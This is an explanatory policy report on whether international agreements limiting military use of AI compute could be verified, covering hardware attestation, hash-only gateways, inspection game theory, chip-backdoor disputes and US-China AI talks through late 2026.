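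Aarne and Petrie propose verifying a narrow claim about a sensitive facility and keeping everything else secret. In one of their examples, a biology laboratory that analyzes dangerous data on powerful GPUs might use flexHEG devices to prove that it hasn't used the data to train a powerful AI model, without revealing what it is studying. Similarly, a military data center could have no outside connection and release only short, verifiable statements that it had complied with a rule, such as a limit on the size of training runs.

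This is more realistic than asking a military site to prove that its work is civilian, and it could restrict the uses that worry a rival most. The rival would also learn more from it than from a cap, since the same 2,000 chips could train a targeting system or schedule aircraft maintenance. However, the claim covers only one facility. In the laboratory's case, Aarne and Petrie add that other measures would have to stop the data from leaving to be processed elsewhere.

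For the same reason, Aarne and Petrie think civilian sites might need checking too. A state that promised not to train a certain kind of weapons model at its military sites could rent a few hundred chips from a commercial cloud company and train the model there. They think states may often trust their intelligence agencies to find all the relevant military facilities, which would make checks on civilian computing unnecessary. But some dangerous military uses may have no easily detected facility. Checks would then have to show that civilian sites weren't doing the work the military sites had given up.

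Rivals already suspect that some commercial sites do military work. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. Iranian state media claimed that Iran targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Satellite images can't confirm or refute such a claim. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it, because AI companies sometimes keep their rental agreements secret.

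### Copies of the model and its answers

A model trained at a certified site doesn't have to stay there. A file of 671 gigabytes fits on a one-terabyte drive that a person could carry in a pocket. Over a connection of 25 gigabits a second, a copy would take

671 × 8 / 25 ≈ 215 seconds

or less than four minutes. The training transcript would still be accurate, and the hash would still match on the certified servers, because a hash identifies a file without counting its copies.

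Aarne and Petrie suggest that flexHEG devices could prevent a model's weights from moving to unapproved hardware. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which the weights stay encrypted and only other chips with the right security features can decrypt them. This would be very useful for a model that has never left such chips, but it can't secure one that its developer has already published, such as the model that the makers of EdgeRunner 20B started from.

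Containing a model is also harder than preventing secret training. Secret training would require tampering with many devices, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that compromising one may be enough to get a finished model out. Suppose the owner of 10,000 devices tries to break into all of them, with a one-in-100,000 chance of succeeding undetected on each. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 10%, and once the model was copied out, nobody could get the copy back.

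Securing the certified model's weights wouldn't stop a military from training another model on its answers, because a commercial service has to send answers to its customers. A front company could ask the certified model for 1.6 million worked examples of route planning, as many records as EdgeRunner's developers used. Military engineers could then train a smaller model on them at another site. To detect this, a verifier would have to recognize the pattern in the requests, which could look like those of any logistics company.

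### One server against thousands of chips

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, but running a copy takes very few. A model with 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek's R1, needs 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has

8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes

One server can therefore hold the whole model and still have 457 gigabytes left for users' requests and other working data.

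The server's eight H200s would draw about 10 kilowatts at 1.3 kilowatts per chip, a thousandth of the limit in Clymer's satellite test. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so the server counts as eight H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements, and the strictest monitoring threshold among them is 16 H100s, twice the server's total.

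If the server generated 1,000 tokens a second across all its users, it would produce 86.4 million tokens a day, or 86,400 answers of 1,000 tokens each. An air force with 500 planners could give each one about 170 answers a day.

At the low end of the scale that Baker and colleagues designed for, say 2,000 chips for 60 days, a project would use 2.88 million chip-hours. An eight-chip server running all year would use about 70,000, or 2.4% as many. Baker and colleagues deliberately excluded small uses, because checking them would mean intruding on smaller clusters and even consumer hardware. It would also require more precise methods than sampling and physical measurement.

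Baker and colleagues think that only two of their six approaches, chip security features and network taps, might extend to small deployments of a frontier model. Whistleblowers and interviews would be unreliable because so few people need to be involved, and a server's electricity use could be smaller than the error in a power reading. The two more promising approaches assume that the verifier knows where the hardware is. They could help keep a model inside the declared cluster, but they couldn't detect a server elsewhere that already had a copy.

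Some military work could still take far more than one server, such as searching millions of programs for weaknesses or analyzing a constant stream of satellite images. Scale also matters for building the best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents if the trend continued. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 4% of that, so its owner would struggle to match the leading developers.

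Aarne and Petrie argue that governing the most powerful models may be enough, because those with the most computing power will stay ahead and can use their lead to prepare defenses. This is a good argument for a treaty about dangers that appear first in the most capable models, but it is much less convincing for a civilian-use treaty, since older models can do military tasks such as translating intercepted messages or planning supply routes.

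### Why weapons are harder to check than data centers

In a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues assess several kinds of agreement. Three of their conclusions directly concern civilian certificates.

| What the agreement covers | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying AI chips to another state | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
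| Rules on data center computing | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limit in the first row is that the supplier has to accept some risk of misuse. Harack and colleagues expect privacy-preserving checks to help slightly, but the risk of later misuse by the recipient would remain.

They answer "no" in the second row because a state can't yet make credible claims about the rules its computations follow. Satellites and spies may reveal the broad outline of a rival's computing, but they can't reliably supply the details of everything its data centers run.

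To reach the "yes" after five years, states would have to install verification hardware in their data centers and together build a neutral data center to check hashed files in private, like the trusted clusters described earlier. They would also have to jointly inspect the hardware at every site and monitor it continuously. Harack and colleagues think engineers might develop and deploy devices outside the chips after as little as several months of focused work.

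The study reaches this optimistic conclusion despite its pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms will keep reducing the computing power needed, and that armed forces will use AI for secret work that a treaty may still have to cover. But the conclusion applies to computing at sites where the equipment is in place. For undeclared sites, the study relies on satellites and intelligence to make false declarations riskier, and these methods become less effective as clusters shrink.

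Weapons remain difficult to verify, according to Harack and colleagues, because they are mobile and states use them for sensitive purposes. A data center stays in one place, where inspectors can examine the wiring and install cameras. A drone may fly with no connection to a verifier, and its owner may have thousands more in storage. A technician could also replace its software within hours of an inspection.

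Aarne and Petrie consider whether a flexHEG device in a drone could verify a narrower promise, for example that a person must take part in certain decisions or that the drone respects particular laws of war. They call the idea speculative. Someone would first have to turn the promise into a rule the device can check, and the designers would have to prevent the owner from swapping the device for an unrestricted chip when war begins. If the device only verified the promise without enforcing it, the owner could stop cooperating at any time. The arrangement might still last if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other withdrew.

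To confirm that the device controls the drone, an inspector would have to see how the device connects to the sensors, motors and weapons. A rival that saw those connections might learn how to jam or deceive the drone.

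## Secrecy and mistrust between rival states

Inspecting a drone's wiring can teach an inspector how to jam it, so even an owner who follows the rules may refuse the inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes many failed arms negotiations to this problem. The problem also applies to data centers.

### Why states turn down deals they want

Two rivals who expect to finish an arms race about as strong as they started would both save money by agreeing not to run it. They rarely agree, seemingly because they fear cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like. States don't allow this because the inspectors would also see things that could help the rival in a war.

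In their model, one state could secretly arm and the other monitors it. An attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ in each period. If it fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ. The deal ends if the attempt succeeds or the monitor detects it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is the total value the deal saves, and so the most the other side could offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the state would be if it armed successfully than if the other side caught and punished it. The cost of trying to arm is k.

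Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the monitor has to detect at least 33% of failed attempts. If that chance doubles to 20%, it has to detect at least 88%. Faster cheating therefore requires much closer monitoring. This is a problem for AI clusters because an operator can switch one to military work by loading different weights.

Greater access raises τ, but it also reveals more about the monitored state's forces. Beyond some point, the monitor would gain more by exploiting that information than by keeping the deal, so the monitored state refuses to go that far. A deal that relies on inspections needs

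lowest τ that deters cheating ≤ highest τ that is safe to allow

If deterrence requires 88% and the monitored state can safely allow only 60%, the deal fails, although both sides would have preferred it to an arms race. According to the model, without this conflict, some level of monitoring short of perfect would always be enough.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the clearest case. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. That office hid the weapons programs and also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

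A state may want to hide its weaknesses as much as its strengths. In 1932 the British Admiralty objected to inspections because some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. British ministers also worried that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it. The naval powers did limit battleships in the same period, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of such large ships without shipyard inspections.

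Coe and Vaynman chose their cases to test the theory, so the cases don't show how often secrecy is the decisive obstacle. Some objections to inspection are exaggerated. By the late 1980s, the Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This conclusion helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

Coe and Vaynman treat the money spent on monitoring as negligible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes it in a model of a pause in frontier AI development. The pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As computing power grows, a secret project would catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving less time to respond, so the conditions for the pause eventually fail. In the model, this happens at about month 32 if the cost of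 monitoring is halved. The month depends on the model's assumptions, but a rule on civilian use would face the same pressure if chips kept improving.

### One cluster for hospitals and generals

According to Coe and Vaynman, the conflict between inspection and secrecy is worst where the thing to be inspected is kept alongside other secrets. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a gap. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have refused a deal that covered the bases, since access to them could have helped the United States choose targets for an attack.

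A cluster that serves only hospitals and banks is more like the reactors. Suppose instead that the state reserves 1,000 of its 10,000 chips for its air force, in the same building, and declares the other 9,000 civilian. The rival learns little that would help it in a war by counting the chips. But to confirm that the 9,000 do civilian work, a person or program has to examine the requests they process, some of which may come from companies with military contracts. To detect air force work disguised as hospital work, the verifier would also want to know what air force work looks like, which the air force can't reveal.

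A stronger test of purpose needs more access to content, but a state most wants to hide the requests that give the clearest evidence of military use.

Even evidence that contains no requests can reveal sensitive information. War on the Rocks considers a rule that two states must declare any training run above a set size. The rule doesn't mention purpose, but checking compliance could reveal how quickly a state can mobilize its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. The table applies the same concern to each kind of evidence in a civilian certificate.

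| Evidence | What it is for | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and location checks | How many chips there are, and where | Shortages, targets for an attack, and how many chips the state could mobilize |
| Signed reports from chips | Approved code and models | The schedule of experiments, and how often chips fail |
| Power and telemetry | Amount and kind of work | Spare capacity, bottlenecks and the efficiency of the software |
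| Training records | Data and code behind a model | The model's design, the training method and secret data |
| Hashes of network traffic | A complete record of what went in and out | How busy the site is, and when |
| Classified requests | Banned uses | Customers' secrets, and the pace of military planning |

Some of these leaks appear only over time. If 9,950 of the 10,000 chips report in March and 9,100 in September, the rival may conclude that the operator can't get replacements. War on the Rocks warns that a state could combine such figures with satellite images, hiring and supply-chain data to estimate when another state's next model will be ready. The rival could also store the reports and analyze them years later with better AI, so the operator has to consider what they might reveal then. The improvements in AI that help a verifier detect a banned training run would also make these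 inferences easier.

Designers of verification schemes take privacy into account. Scher, for example, counts lost privacy as a drawback when ranking 28 ways to verify limits on AI research. But one researcher's ranking can't determine how much exposure a government will accept. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty was acceptable, and no technical expert could have supplied them.

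### Separating the compliance signal

War on the Rocks proposes a design requirement called filterability, which means that monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it picks up, so that the inspected state doesn't have to trust the inspectors to ignore the rest. The state should also be able to check what the equipment collected, what the inspectors kept and whom they told.

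The missile treaty of 1987 offers a good precedent. The United States devised a sensor for the gate of a Soviet missile factory that could reveal whether a departing missile was of the banned type, but not the technical details of permitted ones. Both governments accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. War on the Rocks calls it conjecture whether AI monitoring could likewise detect violations by a state without exposing the details of its permitted work.

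The trusted clusters described earlier, which repeat parts of a computation and release only "pass" or "fail", come closest to it. But one-bit answers can leak a lot if the verifier is free to choose the questions. Twenty answers can single out one possibility among 2^20, or about a million, which would be enough to estimate the size of a secret model very closely. The states would have to fix the questions in advance. If both sides are 99% sure that a test will end in a pass, the average information in the answer is only

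−0.99 log₂(0.99) − 0.01 log₂(0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits

A thousand such answers would carry at most about 81 bits, or ten characters of text.

One-bit (yes-or-no) answers protect secrets when an honest operator would always pass the check, such as whether a training segment matches its record. On a cluster shared by civilian and military users, a verifier might ask whether the air force sent more than 10,000 requests that day. A week of "yes" after months of "no" could warn the rival of an offensive. One-bit answers therefore protect a purely civilian site much better than a shared one.

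Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a trusted cluster. The operator could prove that an agreed classifier had marked every request "permitted" without showing anyone the requests. Such proofs are still too slow for large training runs. They also complicate judging purpose, because in the usual kind of proof the operator has to run the classifier and would therefore see it. Scher and Thiergart wanted to keep the classifier hidden from the operator. The proof would also cover only the requests that the operator included.

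Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data center where both sides would control the building and the machines. But Coe and Vaynman doubt that third-party monitors can avoid the conflict, since each state may fear that the monitor is biased or that the other side's spies will infiltrate it, as the CIA did with the inspectors in Iraq. A neutral data center would also be an unusually valuable target because it would hold secrets from both states. Cankaya's plan for an auditing room at the prover's site avoids moving the data, but the verifier then has to guard a room on its rival's territory.

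### A gateway that sends only hashes

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes part of a filterable system in more detail. Its gateway handles all traffic between a data center and the outside. Like the network tap in Cankaya's plan, the gateway sends the verifier only hashes, which the operator can check.

The gateway also has to stop the operator from smuggling out the results of undeclared work. The operator could hide secret data in fields of network messages that should be random, such as the 32-bit number at the start of each connection. If the cluster opened a million connections a day, these numbers alone could carry four megabytes a day, enough for thousands of short military orders, but copying a 671-gigabyte model at that rate would take about 460 years.

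To prevent this, the gateway replaces such fields with numbers that neither side controls. Each side chooses a random number and commits to it before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as one side chose honestly. The gateway also changes the timing of messages so that an operator can't use short and long pauses as a code. The hashes sent to the verifier are retimed in a similar way, so the verifier's equipment can't leak secrets through their timing.

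Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, with fairly low material costs. Using it would also burden the hospitals, because the operator has to keep every request and answer for as long as the agreement requires. Chat services often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. At a million answers a day and 1,000 tokens each, this formatting alone would fill 200 gigabytes daily. The archive would also contain patients' records that the operator might otherwise have deleted, and a thief could steal them.

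The design achieves filterability for the claim that the traffic record is complete. A facility would then open the data, repeat the work and decide whether the rules allow it, but Cankaya and colleagues leave that facility to others. It would have to judge the purpose of the work, with all the difficulties described above for classifiers and trusted clusters.

### Whose chips would both sides trust?

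Each state also has reason to suspect equipment the other has built. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. A backdoor is a hidden function that lets an outsider read data or take control. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also cited claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

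Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The regulator's announcement contained no technical evidence of a backdoor. A denial can't settle the question either, because it is extremely hard to prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function.

The dispute is awkward for hardware attestation because it would use some functions similar to those China objected to. A location check that American officials regard as verification could look like surveillance to a Chinese regulator, even if it worked as Nvidia described. Washington would have similar doubts about a signed report from a Huawei chip. Verification that relies on Nvidia's keys may also cover a shrinking share of China's computing. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury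 Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips.

One response is to publish the design of the processor that does the checking, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for flexHEG, so that engineers from both states can study it. But a published design doesn't show whether the factory followed it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single method of checking design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. For example, an attacker could alter the impurities in the silicon that determine how its transistors behave, or replace the chip inside its package, and a software update could not repair either change.

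Random inspection of production makes large-scale tampering risky. Inspectors choose finished devices, take them apart and compare them with the plans. The chance of finding at least one altered device follows the same formula as for training segments, with the share of devices opened replacing the share of false segments, and the number of altered devices replacing the number of checks.

In one published example, inspectors sample one in every 1,000 devices, and someone has altered 1,000 devices. The chance of detecting at least one altered device is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Sampling three in every 1,000 would raise it to 95%. If the inspectors could recognize only half of the altered devices they opened, sampling one in every 1,000 would give a 39% chance.

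The method is much weaker against a few altered devices. If an attacker needed only eight, enough for one server that runs a large model, inspectors who opened one device in 1,000 would have a 0.8% chance of finding any of them. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to open about 31% of all devices, and an opened device is usually useless afterwards. Inspectors would also have to guard the remaining devices until installation, or someone could swap them after the test.

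The states could instead install duplicate processors, one from each bloc, and accept a result only if both produce it, much as in Cankaya's auditing room. Forging a certificate would then require compromising both. But if both processors see the same data, either could leak it, so the prover needs to be able to monitor their outputs. Either side could also block a valid certificate by making its own processor return a different result. A third supplier could help investigators find the faulty machine, if the two states can agree on one that neither controls.

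Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that avoids much of the problem because it contains no processor that both sides must trust. It is the most convincing answer to the fear of backdoors, since it would still work if China used only Chinese chips and the United States used only American ones.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

In their public accounts of meetings up to late November 2026, American and Chinese officials describe alerts about AI incidents, tests of new models and human control of the technology. They do not mention verifying what data centers compute.

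The American and Chinese governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, in California. A follow-up meeting in Switzerland the next year went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two sides still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

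The United States and China held no official dialogue on AI for about two years after May 2024, when the last one took place according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In September, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported exchanges on AI during trade consultations. Days later, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

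The most concrete result so far is a planned channel for the United States and China to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says in Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a system for making its own companies report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerts. He expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Secrecy is a problem even for this modest step, because a short warning can reveal a security failure. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

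On November 10, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

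Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans in control of military AI has no verification method. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. To check compliance directly, an inspector would have to know who made a decision inside a command post, which is probably even more secret than the workload of a shared cluster.

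Export controls still cause distrust. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington released its new rule on renting advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it. An American proposal to inspect Chinese data centers would probably meet the suspicion that Sullivan described, unless Washington offered something in return, such as the relief from export controls that Shavit suggested in 2023. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.
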